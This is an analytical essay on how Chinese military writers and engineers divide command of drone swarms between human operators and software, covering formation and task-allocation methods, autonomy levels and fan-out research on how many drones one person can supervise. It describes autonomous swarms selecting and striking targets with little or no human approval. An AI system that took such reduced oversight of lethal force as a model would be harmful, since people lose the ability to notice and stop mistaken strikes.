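The "loyal wingman" mode is the closest of these definitions to the pilot's old job. A crewed aircraft leads several drones, and humans have authority over the drones, their sensors and their weapons. On a human's order, the drones scout far ahead, jam or deceive the enemy, or release weapons. Each drone is only a forward "sensor" and "shooter", so the human decides where it goes, what it examines and when it fires. This mode suits small numbers of drones, because the person making all these decisions may also be flying an aircraft. Chen and Xu think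 China could use old J-6 and J-7 fighters converted into drones in this way.

A distributed drone swarm, like a bee swarm, has no leader. Its members can follow simple rules, and Chen and Xu list three for avoiding collisions: drones move in the same direction as their neighbours, stay close to them, and do not hit them. Each drone needs information only about nearby aircraft, so a drone in a swarm of 200 may have no more neighbours to track than one in a swarm of 50. This explains the claim, which Chen and Xu also report, that coordination does not depend on the number of drones and that aircraft can join or leave without disturbing the rest.

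A group that followed only these three rules would stay together but go nowhere in particular, so somebody has to give it a destination or a task. According to a newspaper report on CETC's 119-drone flight in 2017, cited by Chen and Xu, people need only issue the task, and the drones carry it out by themselves. But a task could be as simple as "photograph this bridge" or as broad as "destroy the air defences in this area", which would require the swarm to work out what counts as an air defence.

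In mothership warfare, a larger aircraft carries small drones close to the target and releases them, which makes up for their low speed and short range. A human decides when and where to release them, and the decision is difficult to reverse. What happens next depends on whether the mothership only carries the drones or also commands them. In one sequence that Chen and Xu describe, a small drone finds and analyses a target, reports to the mothership, receives an instruction, attacks, and reports again so that a further strike can follow. Either a crew or a computer on board the mothership could give the instruction, and the description does not specify which. If a crew gives it, a human may decide on each attack.

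The carrier is also an obvious target. Chinese writers on swarm defence recommend destroying the "hive" before it releases its drones. If the supervisor is on board, that attack would remove the supervisor as well as the aircraft.

The methods engineers use to keep drones in formation reflect the same choices. In the leader-follower method, drones keep their positions relative to a real aircraft. In the virtual-leader method, they follow a point that exists only in software. An operator who moves that point across a map is doing something like flying an imaginary aircraft that any number of real ones can follow. Behaviour-based control relies on rules like those that govern the bee swarm.

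### Steering a group through a few members

An operator can also steer a large group by sending signals to a few of its members. Lü and colleagues report recent progress in this technique, which engineers call pinning control (牵制控制). In a simple version, each drone adjusts its heading towards those of its neighbours, and a few "pinned" drones are also drawn towards the heading that the operator wants:

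dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ − xᵢ) − gᵢ(xᵢ − s)

Here xᵢ is the heading of drone i, and s is the desired heading. aᵢⱼ is 1 if drones i and j exchange information and 0 otherwise. gᵢ measures how strongly the operator's signal influences drone i, and is zero for drones that are not pinned. If the two-way links join all the drones into one network and at least one drone is pinned, every heading eventually settles at s. Drones that never receive the signal respond to it indirectly, through the movement of the others.

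The group may respond slowly, though. The slowest part of the error shrinks at a rate no higher than the sum of all the gᵢ divided by the number of drones. In a swarm of 96 drones with one pinned drone and a pull of 1 per second, that part takes at least 96 seconds to fall to about 37% of its starting size. With 12 drones pinned at the same strength, the minimum is eight seconds. Doubling the swarm without pinning more drones doubles the minimum.

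These figures are only illustrative, because real aircraft have limited turning rates and imperfect links. They show how one person can direct 96 drones while sending signals to 12, or to one, and why a larger swarm might respond more slowly even when the operator has no more work to do. A commander who intervenes seconds before a strike needs a fast response. Sending a stop order directly to every drone would be safer but would need more radio capacity. Lü and colleagues also single out cooperation over limited bandwidth as a subject.

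### What the human keeps

By 2020 Chinese authors were asking which work should go to people and which to swarms, a question Chen Yugong took up that year. PLA theorists later gave one answer in an article on winning through numbers, which the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute summarises in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. They argue that small, cheap, mass-produced uncrewed systems can bring victory if China controls their cost and keeps units supplied with them. They concede that morale, command and training also affect the result, but say large numbers of drones can partly make up for weaknesses in these areas because machines do not suffer from fatigue or mental stress.

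These writers still leave strategic judgment, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments to people. According to the Strategic Studies Institute, many PLA articles on intelligent warfare stress the human factor in this way, so the writers who expect most from swarms generally do not propose removing commanders.

People can make strategic judgments and plan objectives before launch, when there is time to think and consult. Sudden developments happen during the mission, and a person has to notice them before responding. If a column of refugees enters an area that 200 drones are searching, the theorists' principle gives the decision to a human. That person can make it only if the software recognises the column as unusual and reports it, or if someone happens to be watching the right camera. A division of labour that leaves surprises to people therefore relies on the software to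 identify them, which is one of the harder tasks for software.

Hua Ji (2023) described the human's role historically, in three stages, from machines that humans operate to autonomous machines. Li's three loop levels are similar, but they classify the relation between a person and a drone, and one drone could pass through all of them in a single flight. A soldier could steer it after launch, it could then follow preset instructions, and after losing its link it could act on its interpretation of the commander's intent. Hua's stages follow one another in time, so an army that has reached a later stage has presumably left the earlier one behind.

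A commander can choose among levels of control to suit the mission, for example close control near a city and looser control over the open sea. Treating the levels as stages makes supervision a temporary arrangement until the machines improve, and an army that decides to keep it may appear backward. Ditter finds that China has lagged in research on autonomous swarms, which adds to the pressure to move past supervision. Ditter also sees an intention to speed up the development and use of swarms, and attributes it partly to a perceived threat from advances in American drones. Neither the lag nor the threat shows that the final stage would work better in war than a well-designed middle one.

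### Crewed platforms or the commander's intent

Writers disagree most sharply about how much a drone should work out for itself. On 20 April 2023, PLA Daily (2023) published an article that favours keeping people close to the machines. Its author wants uncrewed vehicles to be capable "partners" and extended "arms" of the crewed vehicles they team with. This would require drones to approach the speed, altitude and manoeuvrability of the aircraft they accompany, and ground robots to cross the same terrain as crewed vehicles. The author writes that uncrewed systems are still comparatively weak and have developed separately, with technical standards that make it hard to form teams.

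The author wants uncrewed platforms to carry out orders from crewed ones with relative autonomy. Each order sets a starting state, an end state and constraints on what happens in between. Within those limits, the platform keeps formation and avoids threats automatically. For instance, a crew might order four drones to fly from their present position to a river crossing, arriving at 06:00, while staying below 300 metres and avoiding a certain town. The drones would choose their own route.

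Li's human-outside-the-loop category requires much more of the drone. A drone that acts on its understanding of the commander's intent may receive only the purpose, such as keeping the enemy from crossing the river. It has to decide for itself whether to watch the crossing, block the road to it, attack vehicles or wait. The drone must therefore infer the end state, which a person provides in the PLA Daily author's scheme. If it infers wrongly, it could attack the wrong target even while executing the attack perfectly.

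The PLA Daily article does not defend full human control either. It describes the autonomy of current uncrewed platforms as low and expresses doubt that a team can rely entirely on control by the people in its crewed vehicles when fighting is complex, fast and uncertain. The dispute is about how far to loosen control and how soon. Some of the disagreement may arise because the writers have different periods in mind. A writer thinking mainly of present equipment has good reason to keep humans in control in the end state, while one writing about the main mode of future operations can assume better software.

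In one of the methods Chen and Xu describe, a crewed aircraft directs a swarm from behind, which it can do only while its signals get through. Writers who expect heavy enemy jamming have to give the drones enough autonomy to continue alone or accept that they will stop. Jamming also prevents a human from correcting the swarm's mistaken inferences. With dependable links, a commander could safely supervise a highly autonomous swarm, but there would be much less reason to build one.

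The usual argument for reducing the operator's role further is speed. The Chinese news site Huanqiu reported a US Air Force research centre's view that operators still limit swarms because people take in information and make decisions too slowly. In future, according to that view, a single instruction might be enough, and the swarm would choose the time and route of its attack and distinguish enemy from friend. This argument is American, so it would be wrong to quote it as the PLA's position, but the report does present Chinese readers with a case for removing the operator and implies that a rival may act on it.

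### Chaos in command

Chinese authors have also warned that the supervisor's new job, commanding many unmanned systems at once, may cause chaos. Even a competent commander can face this problem, because any two drones could in principle get in each other's way, for example by crossing paths, jamming each other's radios or attacking the same target while another goes untouched. There are 96 × 95 ÷ 2 = 4,560 pairs among 96 drones, and 19,900 among 200. Software can settle most of these conflicts within a single swarm, but it is less likely to settle them between two swarms from different manufacturers, or between a swarm and a nearby artillery unit whose commander does not know where the drones are going.

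More autonomy changes the problem but does not remove it. Yang Feilong and Li Shijiang argued in PLA Daily in March 2020 that each member of a swarm must understand its own role, position and state within the group, and that without this shared understanding a swarm is only an increase in numbers. Drones that share a picture of the situation can coordinate without asking anyone, but if that picture is wrong they will coordinate just as efficiently, and a commander who sees an orderly formation on the screen may have little reason to suspect an error.

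The proposed answer to the danger of chaos is to rebuild command methods and write orders that machines can read. A traditional order, such as "Support the advance on the left", relies on a trained officer who knows the plan to interpret it. Software needs an area with coordinates, a start and end time, permitted heights, permitted actions and a rule for what to do if the link fails. Such an order can be sent quickly to many drones, and a computer can check it against other orders before launch. If one swarm has permission to use a valley from 06:00 to 06:20 and another from 06:10 to 06:30, the software can report the ten-minute overlap.

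This remedy fits the PLA Daily author's kind of autonomy better than Li's. An explicit end state is easy to put into a format. A commander's intent is much harder, because its value lies in guiding subordinates through unforeseen situations. All the systems involved must also share the format, but the PLA Daily author complains of separate technical standards.

Machine-readable orders would move part of the human's work to before the mission, and often to other people. Staff officers would fill in the areas, limits and permissions, and the person at the console would supervise a swarm acting on their choices. Command by intervention would then depend on details of the format, such as a field that could set whether the swarm must request approval before it attacks. If that field is set to "no", a supervisor can still try to stop a strike, but must first notice that it is about to happen.

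## What does the operator do, and what does the software do?

Chinese engineers describe the operator's role most clearly for the period before take-off. Once the drones are flying, software does more of the work, and the technical papers are vaguer about what the operator still does. In reviews of crewed and uncrewed cooperation, a pilot directs the drones from a nearby aircraft, while in papers on swarm testing, the operator is at a ground station. An account of a whole mission has to combine these different systems, and a truck-launched swarm such as Atlas may divide the work differently.

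### Planning and launch

Planning involves people in several places. In their review, Lü and colleagues describe a model of an air-to-air attack in which the main command centre draws up the battle plan and a ground station then plans the drones' tasks before take-off. The crew of a crewed aircraft takes control only when all the aircraft have reached the combat area. The pilot could truthfully claim to control the drones alone, but people at two other sites had already decided where the drones would go and why.

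Sun, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Research Status and Prospect of UAV Swarm Combat Mission Planning*, who work at the PLA's Naval Command College and in a PLA unit, analyse two main parts of swarm planning: allocating tasks and planning routes. Computers can treat both as optimisation problems. In a simple version of task allocation, the software looks for the cheapest set of pairings between drones and tasks:

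minimise Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is 1 if drone i takes task j and 0 otherwise, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that pairing. Each drone may take at most one task, and each task must get enough drones. With 96 drones and 30 tasks there are 2,880 possible pairings, too many for a person to compare. People still choose the tasks and define the cost, which could include fuel, time, the risk of losing the drone or the danger to civilians. The danger to civilians affects the plan only if someone includes it in the costs or constraints.

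The launch is largely mechanical. *Research on the Comprehensive Test Standard for UAV Swarm* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2025), from an aviation standards institute, describes a test platform that launches small drones in close succession with automatic pneumatic catapults or elastic cords. According to Ditter, CETC's 2020 test also released drones from a helicopter. The 2025 paper does not specify who orders the launch or who can halt it halfway. A halt could leave 48 drones in the air with a plan written for 96, and someone would have to decide whether they should continue.

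### Transit and search

Software has the largest share of the work in transit. In CETC's 2020 test, the drones already flew in formation and changed formation, and Lü and colleagues list formation-keeping, collision avoidance and tracking as the main problems of cooperative control. The operator mostly watches. On the test platform He and colleagues describe, the ground station displays flight data for each drone, and the operator can set parameters, change tasks and, in an emergency, bring a single drone home manually. If jamming interrupts a drone's task, the drone resumes the task automatically when the jamming stops, or the operator guides the drone to a chosen place.

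These controls are extensive, but the platform exists to collect data safely. A combat console might not have them, and even if it did, the operator might not have time to use them.

The choice of route-planning method also affects what the operator has to notice. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares several methods. In one family, the software treats the destination as attracting the drone and obstacles as repelling it. This needs little computing power, but a drone can get stuck where attraction and repulsion balance. On the operator's screen, a fixed-wing drone circling because it is stuck may look the same as one waiting for the rest of the group. Methods based on machine learning are more robust and react quickly, but they need large amounts of data beforehand.

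In the search phase, each sensor has to be assigned an area to examine. Lü and colleagues treat this as another allocation problem for software. They describe drones as having precise sensors that vary little between aircraft, but say that drones interpret what they record poorly. Pilots understand a situation better and adapt to it more easily, but they differ from one another and get tired. The obvious division of labor is for drones to collect information and people to interpret it.

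How much the operator can interpret depends on what the drones transmit. Lü and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a system can combine information. They recommend combining raw data for sensors on the same aircraft, because it requires a fast link. Between aircraft, they prefer to combine extracted features, such as a vehicle's outline and direction of travel. At the highest level, each participant contributes a conclusion, such as "enemy command vehicle". An operator who receives only the conclusion has no picture to check it against.

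Lü's team also reports a method for coordinating a group over a link with a bandwidth of one bit, which would be valuable under jamming. But a link fast enough to coordinate drones may be far too slow for video, so a swarm could keep working well together while its operator sees almost nothing.

### From identification to damage assessment

The division of work between operator and software is least settled in the identification phase. Lü and colleagues say that people and machines need a picture of the battlefield that both can interpret before they can make decisions together, but they find no complete theory or framework for producing one. They also describe Chinese research on human-machine interaction as early-stage, with shallow theory and few applications. Even without such a theory, CETC has shown Atlas choosing among three targets by itself.

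Lü and colleagues describe an "on the loop" arrangement for assigning drones to targets, with three layers of software between the pilot and the drones. One layer communicates with the pilot, another coordinates tasks among the drones, and the third communicates with the drones' own software and adjusts how control is shared. The pilot can influence the assignments without having to match each drone to a target.

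Software can change the task allocation after the human has seen it. *UAV Swarm On-line Mission Planning Method Based on Dynamic Allocation Strategy* (2023), an article in the Chinese journal *Acta Armamentarii*, presents software that replans the tasks of a mixed swarm during the mission. In simulations, some with real equipment connected, the method performed better and lost less time when plans had to change. It would help a swarm recover from losses, but the swarm might not carry out the plan that a commander approved before launch.

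Replanning is difficult when something happens that the designers did not anticipate. PLA theorists want people to deal with sudden developments, but the engineering to support this is weak. According to Lü and colleagues, there is very little research on unexpected events in crewed and uncrewed teams, although such events are common and can greatly reduce a team's performance.

In the air-to-air model, the crewed aircraft controls the drones during the attack. Lü and colleagues do not specify whether the crew approves each target or orders the attack as a whole. A swarm launched from trucks may have no crewed aircraft nearby. Control must then pass to the software or to an operator on the ground, who is further away and depends on the data link.

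Damage assessment could follow the same path. He and colleagues include it in their reconnaissance tests for swarms, as a task that several drones perform together. UAS Vision's *China Leaks Blueprint for Drone War Dominance* reports on an article by a PLA team in *Fire Control & Command Control*, the journal that also published Sun and colleagues. The team wants drones to stay over the battlefield after the first attack, assess the damage and decide whether further action is needed. This could mean that the drones send an assessment to a human or that they start another attack. In the second case, one order from an operator might start a series of strikes.

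### Five levels of coordination

Zhang and colleagues define five levels of coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The drones' autonomy and the human's controls both increase from one level to the next.

| Level | What the crewed aircraft does | What the uncrewed aircraft can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Exchanges data with the drones through a ground station | Follow a fixed control scheme |
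| 2 | Receives the drones' data directly | Cope with uncertainty, diagnose faults and reconfigure themselves |
| 3 | Controls the drones' payload | Make decisions and replan when the task or situation changes |
| 4 | Controls the drones' flight | Interact and cooperate with other aircraft or systems |
| 5 | Controls launch and recovery | Learn, and organise themselves as a swarm |

At level 5 the crew has the most controls, but it should need them less than at any other level if the software works. The crew controls launch and recovery, so it decides when the mission begins and ends, but a self-organising swarm may manage itself for most of the time in between. Level 3 is also ambiguous, because the payload the crew controls can be a camera or a weapon.

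The middle column resembles the levels of control in NATO's standard 4586 for drone control systems, and Zhang and colleagues cite an introduction to that standard. The levels describe the connection between a crew and its drones but don't specify how many drones the crew has, so a crew could reach level 4 with two drones or with forty.

The review also provides little evidence about Chinese practice. Its table of 19 test programmes lists American and British projects and one joint American-Australian project, but no Chinese ones. It does cite Chinese news reports about drones that guide attack helicopters to their targets, a much smaller task than directing a swarm.

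### Why the ratio can grow

An idea similar to command by intervention appears in engineering. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2015 Chinese paper, three years older than Li Jiafu's article, on decision-making with "limited intervention" in mixed teams. If people intervene only at certain points, their work depends on how many such points there are, and adding aircraft does not necessarily add many.

Suppose the operator commands u separate units and makes d routine decisions for each. Let N be the number of drones and p the proportion of drones with a problem that the software refers to the operator. The number of decisions in a mission is then

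D = u × d + p × N

A unit can be a single drone, a group or the whole swarm. The figures below are for 96 drones on a one-hour flight. They assume five routine decisions for each unit (route, search area, target, attack and return) and a problem with one drone in twelve, or eight problems in all.

| What the operator commands | Routine decisions | Average time between them | Decisions including problems |
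|---|---|---|---|
| 96 aircraft | 480 | 7.5 seconds | 488 |
| Eight groups of twelve | 40 | 90 seconds | 48 |
| One mission | 5 | 12 minutes | 13 |

An operator with 96 separate drones can in principle see each one's position and camera picture and change its route or target, but making a decision every 7.5 seconds leaves hardly any time to look at the pictures.

If an operator controls eight groups, the screen might show the centre of each group and the number of drones still flying. If one drone in a group of twelve strays six kilometres from the others, the group's centre moves by only 500 metres, which the operator could easily overlook. The operator can send the group to another valley or order it to attack a target, but the software chooses which drone attacks and how it gets there.

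When the operator gives the whole swarm one mission order, they may see only how much of the area it has searched and which targets it has found. The same stray drone then moves the centre of the swarm by about 63 metres. The operator can change the objective, the area or the limits, or cancel the mission, but can no longer hold back the northern half of the swarm while the southern half attacks unless the order provides for two halves. If the order fixes all five routine decisions in advance, the operator makes only one decision, at the start.

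A console could offer all three views. The ground station that He and colleagues describe keeps data for each drone, so an operator who normally commands groups could still open a single drone's record. But the operator needs a reason to choose that record over the other 95.

By the same arithmetic, a developer can advertise a much higher ratio without giving the operator much more work. If the eight groups grow from 12 drones each to 25, the swarm grows from 96 to 200. The routine decisions stay at 40, and the problems rise from 8 to about 17. The operator makes about 57 decisions instead of 48, roughly a fifth more, for more than twice as many drones. Both swarms fall in the size class that He and colleagues call "medium", which runs from 64 to 256 drones.

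Once routine work no longer limits the ratio, it is therefore limited by the problems that reach the operator. A developer can reduce p with software that either solves more problems itself or reports fewer of them. Both reduce the operator's workload equally, so a low workload in a test is poor evidence that the swarm is working well. A rule that a person must approve every strike would add one decision per engagement, regardless of how the drones are grouped.

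*Manned and unmanned aerial vehicles cooperative combat framework*, a paper from Beihang University, adds a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, to reduce the excessive burden on pilots who control drones. Pilots give tasks in ordinary language, and the system matches each task to a policy stored on the drone in advance. At key points the drones report back and continue when the crewed aircraft confirms.

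Such confirmations return some decisions to the pilot. With eight groups and four confirmation points each, the pilot would have 32 confirmations to make. The stored policies also restrict what a pilot can order, because an unusual instruction could be matched to the nearest available policy. The pilot might discover the mismatch only from the drones' behaviour. The framework reportedly reduced the pilots' burden in beyond-visual-range combat scenarios.

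### How orders reach the drones

How orders reach the drones determines which corrections the operator can make. When a central computer commands each drone, the operator can inspect a single plan before the drones act. The operator can also change one drone's task, although the computer may then have to reassign others. Zhang and colleagues say that central optimisation produces good solutions for the group as a whole, but find that it cannot accurately represent large allocation problems in complex surroundings or the chance events of a battle.

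If lead drones pass the orders on, the operator of eight groups needs contact with only eight aircraft. Each leader relays orders to eleven others and sends back a summary. This saves radio capacity, but the operator sees only what the leaders transmit. If an enemy shoots down a leader, the operator may be unable to reach eleven undamaged drones until another leader takes over. Zhang and colleagues also discuss hybrid methods that combine central and distributed allocation, which they consider difficult to design and dependent on reliable data links.

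Drones can also divide tasks among themselves, for example by auction. Suppose a scout drone announces a target, and three armed drones reply that they can arrive in two, three and five minutes. The drone that can arrive in two minutes gets the task. An operator might have preferred the slowest one because its route avoids a town, but the auction reflects that preference only if somebody built it into the bidding rules beforehand. To cancel the task, the operator has to get a message to the winning drone before it attacks.

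Zhang and colleagues describe distributed methods as fast, flexible and robust, but say that current drones have limited intelligence and computing power, so the solutions are often poor for the group as a whole. An operator may therefore have to accept a worse allocation to get a swarm that keeps working after losses, without seeing an overall plan to compare it with.

In the least centralised structure that Lü and colleagues describe, drones can make their own decisions, and crewed and uncrewed aircraft are equal partners with complementary strengths. Partnership is a reasonable description of how the aircraft share information but a poor one of command, because a commander must be able to stop a drone that would otherwise continue.

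The division of work can also change during a flight. Lü and colleagues describe a design by Roth, Schulte and others in which a pilot manages the crewed aircraft and a commander plans the mission for that aircraft and the drones. Software helps both and adjusts its autonomy to their workload. If it takes over more when they are busy, people could lose influence during an attack, when several targets appear at once and mistakes are hardest to reverse.

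## How many drones can one person supervise?

Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep working effectively at once. It depends on how long each robot can work unattended and how much of the operator's time it takes when it needs help. By this measure, one person could plausibly direct 96 or 200 drones in groups, but could not give each drone individual attention during a short attack.

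### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, begin with a robot whose user has stopped paying attention to it. The robot works well for a while, then gets worse, perhaps because it meets an obstacle or comes to the end of its last instruction. Its neglect time (NT) is the time until its performance falls below an acceptable level. The operator then has to work out what is wrong and give a new instruction. Olsen and Goodrich call this interaction effort, since most of it is thinking, but engineers usually measure it as interaction time (IT). Fan-out (FO) is

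FO = (NT + IT) ÷ IT = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose each drone needs ten seconds of attention and then works well alone for five minutes. After attending to the first drone, the operator has 300 seconds before that drone needs help again, which is enough time to attend to 30 others, for a total of 31. For one operator to serve 96 drones, each would have to work unattended for 950 seconds, or about 16 minutes. For 200 drones, each would have to do so for 1,990 seconds, or about 33 minutes.

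Neglect time varies with the task. An operator can leave a drone alone for much longer when it is circling over the sea than when it is thirty seconds from a target. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into trouble, although it is no more capable. Measured neglect time also depends on how researchers define good performance. If they measure speed towards a goal, a robot heading quickly into a dead end scores well until it has to turn back, and a drone flying straight at the wrong vehicle would also score well.

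Olsen and Goodrich expect interaction time to grow with the size of the group, because the operator has to remember the state and abilities of more robots. If it rose from ten seconds per drone to fifteen, fan-out in the example would fall from 31 to 21.

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* uses activity time, which is how long a robot can act effectively before it needs a new command, instead of neglect time, which is how long people are willing to leave it unsupervised. The two can be very different for an armed drone. It may be able to fly for twenty minutes without a command, but a commander may not want to leave it unwatched for that long.

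Olsen and Goodrich also describe two ways to measure fan-out directly. One is to repeat a task with more and more robots until adding another no longer improves the result, which takes many trials. The other is to give the operator too many robots and count, at regular intervals, how many are working at an acceptable level. The average count is the fan-out. If 96 drones are in the air and an average of 60 are doing useful work, the fan-out is 60, though a broadcaster could still report one person with 96 drones.

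The formula is only a rough guide. In *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025), Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, including Goodrich, propose a model that they report is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

### Time spent waiting for the operator

In the basic formula, the operator is free at the moment a drone needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that a drone spends waiting (WT):

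FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

Drones spend part of the wait in a queue, because a person can solve only one complex problem at a time. If jamming disturbs 12 drones at once and each problem takes ten seconds to solve, the last drone waits 110 seconds and the average wait is 55 seconds. A ground robot can often stop while it waits, but a fixed-wing drone has to keep flying.

Drones also wait when the operator has not noticed that they need help. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The delay can last from seconds to minutes, and it can be caused by heavy work or by the boredom of having little to do.

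In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, predictions of how many drones one person could control fell by up to 67% once waiting was included, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even in a highly automated system with management by exception, where the operator steps in only when something needs correcting, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waiting predicted. These percentages come from operators with four simulated drones, so applying them to the earlier example is only an illustration, but they would reduce its 31 drones to about 10 and 20.

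Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit. In the example, an operator with 31 drones would be busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. The table gives the neglect time that different numbers of drones would require if each drone or group needed ten seconds of attention.

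| Under one operator | No waiting | Ten seconds of waiting each time | No waiting, operator busy 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 groups | 1 min 10 s | 2 min 20 s | 1 min 44 s |
| 31 drones | 5 min | 10 min | 7 min 13 s |
| 96 drones | 15 min 50 s | 31 min 40 s | 22 min 41 s |
| 200 drones | 33 min 10 s | 1 h 6 min 20 s | 47 min 27 s |

A neglect time of 16 minutes, or even 33, is credible for drones on their way to a search area if software keeps them in formation and prevents collisions. With ten seconds of waiting, however, each of the 200 drones would have to fly unattended for more than an hour, roughly the whole flight of a small fixed-wing drone.

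Conditions in an attack change too quickly for such long periods of neglect. If the attack lasts three minutes, an operator who spends ten seconds on each drone reaches 18. Dividing the time equally would give each of 96 drones just under two seconds, and each of 200 drones less than one. With group control, the same operator could spend about 22 seconds on each of eight groups. A group's problem may take longer to understand than a single drone's, but even at 30 seconds per group, the required neglect time is only three and a half minutes.

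Cummings and Mitchell collected experimental results that are much lower than the Chinese claims. In simulations with various levels of autonomy, one operator controlled 1 to 12 aircraft or 1 to 8 ground vehicles. Their formula is for vehicles that work independently of one another, so these results do not rule out one operator supervising many more drones that coordinate among themselves.

### More than 100 robots in a mock town

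The best evidence that one person can direct a swarm of this size comes from a field test in the United States. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran a series of exercises with large groups of drones and ground robots. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one "swarm commander" at a time directed more than 100 robots around a mock town used for military training. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its title's question with "Yes!".

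The commander viewed a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual-reality headset and could start all or part of a mission plan the team had prepared beforehand. The commander could also order extra "tactics", such as inspecting a building. If the commander did not choose the vehicles, software assigned suitable ones near the site. A building inspection used five drones, one for each of four sides and one for the roof (Brown and Adams, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). A commander could therefore use 100 drones to inspect 20 buildings at once by giving 20 orders, or a single command if the orders were already in the plan.

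In an interview for Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Julie Adams said that the commander's workload rose while adjusting a tactic and dropped once the order had gone out. Starting the prepared mission plan barely changed the workload, because the commander only had to press a button. The number of vehicles was therefore a poor guide to the commander's workload.

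To measure workload, the researchers attached physiological sensors to the commander. An algorithm estimated the mental, speech, hearing and physical workload from the sensor data and added a modelled value for the visual workload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2%, or about 390, indicated overload. This low share can fit the paper's abstract, which describes the commander as crossing the overload threshold "frequently", because the episodes were short. Adams put them at three to five minutes, typically in stressful conditions such as a day with winds of 29 miles per hour. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* gives 3 minutes 35 seconds for the longest continuous overload in one part of a mission.

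A few minutes of overload matter little in a three-hour reconnaissance mission, but a swarm attack could be over within those few minutes. The overall percentage therefore understates the problem for combat, where overload is most likely when mistakes do the most harm.

The thousands of estimates also came from only two commanders, both members of the team and trained on its system. The estimates are good evidence that these two people could do the job, but weak evidence about how many soldiers could learn it. In a press release from Oregon State University, Adams called the work a "first step" towards further data and said it was not "a final solution".

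The press release refers to swarms of up to 250 vehicles, but Brown and Adams write that the team's whole fleet in the final exercise consisted of 183 real vehicles, 139 drones and 44 ground robots. The system could mix real and simulated vehicles, which may explain the difference. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so many would have been on the ground or returning at any given time. Staff changed the batteries by hand, so the swarm needed more people than its one commander.

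The software helped in large part by lengthening neglect time. A drone with a low battery could call for a replacement and fly home without involving the commander. In the interview, Adams said that one person could supervise more vehicles if the vehicles recovered from unexpected events on their own and did not need attention even every ten minutes. With ten seconds of attention for each vehicle, ten minutes of neglect gives a fan-out of 61. Individual attention at that rate therefore cannot explain how one person supervised more than 100 vehicles, but group orders could.

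According to the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*, the robots mapped the area and looked for a high-value target while avoiding simulated enemies. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and explosive devices. As Adams and colleagues explain, a robot's camera read a tag, and software looked up what it represented and triggered any response the robot needed to make. Robots could then "neutralize" an enemy over a Bluetooth link. Their description of this process doesn't mention any approval by the commander. Because the tags identified enemies and civilians unambiguously, they also removed the hardest part of a decision to strike, which is telling the two apart on a real street.

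### Watching drones on a screen

The NUDT footage showed researchers following drones on a screen. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested a similar but much simpler task in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*. They recruited 34 people online and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the participants had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. Sixteen people watched swarms of 4 to 20 drones, with the number changing by at most two from one clip to the next. The other 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes of up to 16.

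Small changes in swarm size had little effect on accuracy, but people were less accurate when the swarm grew by eight drones than when its size stayed the same, and more accurate when it shrank by eight. After a small decrease, people often rated their workload as high as before or higher, as if the effort of watching the larger swarm had not worn off. After a small increase, they often rated it no higher, or lower, than with a swarm that had been that size all along. These differences disappeared when the changes were large.

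In combat, a swarm's size would change as drones are shot down, lose contact or arrive in later waves. An operator who can manage a steady group of 96 may do worse when a second launcher suddenly doubles a group of 48 to 96. But Hunt and colleagues did not test swarms anywhere near that size, and their participants were members of the public who gave no orders and made no decisions about strikes. Hunt and colleagues also say that software could do most of this monitoring, leaving people to assign tasks and deal with new problems. They consider it impractical to set one manageable swarm size for all purposes, because the limit varies widely with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

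A different method suits pilots who command drones from their own aircraft. *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response To Understand Situational Awareness* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a pilot where particular drones were, timed how long the pilot took to look at the right place, and compared the times as the number of drones grew. The same test would be useful on a Chinese swarm console, because an operator who needs half a minute to find one drone among 200 is not supervising it in any practical sense.

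Cummings and Mitchell's simulation came closer to a strike decision. Its operators supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air defences. They followed the drones' progress, changed routes when something unexpected happened and, in some cases, armed and fired the weapons themselves. But the drones took off with targets already assigned, and the arming and firing controls worked only when a drone met the simulation's rules of engagement. The operators had to act at the right time but did not have to choose what to attack, so the results cannot show how well one person would judge the targets of 96 drones.

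### Chinese experiments and the Chinese ratios

Chinese researchers have studied drone operators for at least two decades. In *Experiment research on situation awareness of the operators for unmanned aerial vehicle* (2006), Yi, Song and colleagues divided 30 male servicemen into ten teams, had them operate a drone simulator under different workloads and mission times, and gave them questionnaires. Situation awareness fell as workload rose. The researchers wanted a basis for designing better controls. If the teams were equal in size, each had three people, which is closer to the crew of a large drone than to one person supervising a swarm.

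Huang, Alqatami and Zhang (2024), at Tsinghua University in Beijing, studied how different combinations of aerial and ground vehicles affect an operator's workload and performance, again in a search rather than an attack (*Combinatorial Effects of Unmanned Vehicles on Operator's Mental Workload and Performance*). The study is relevant to the mixed swarms that CETC's institute lists as unfinished, because an operator may need different information from a drone and a ground robot even when both are searching the same street.

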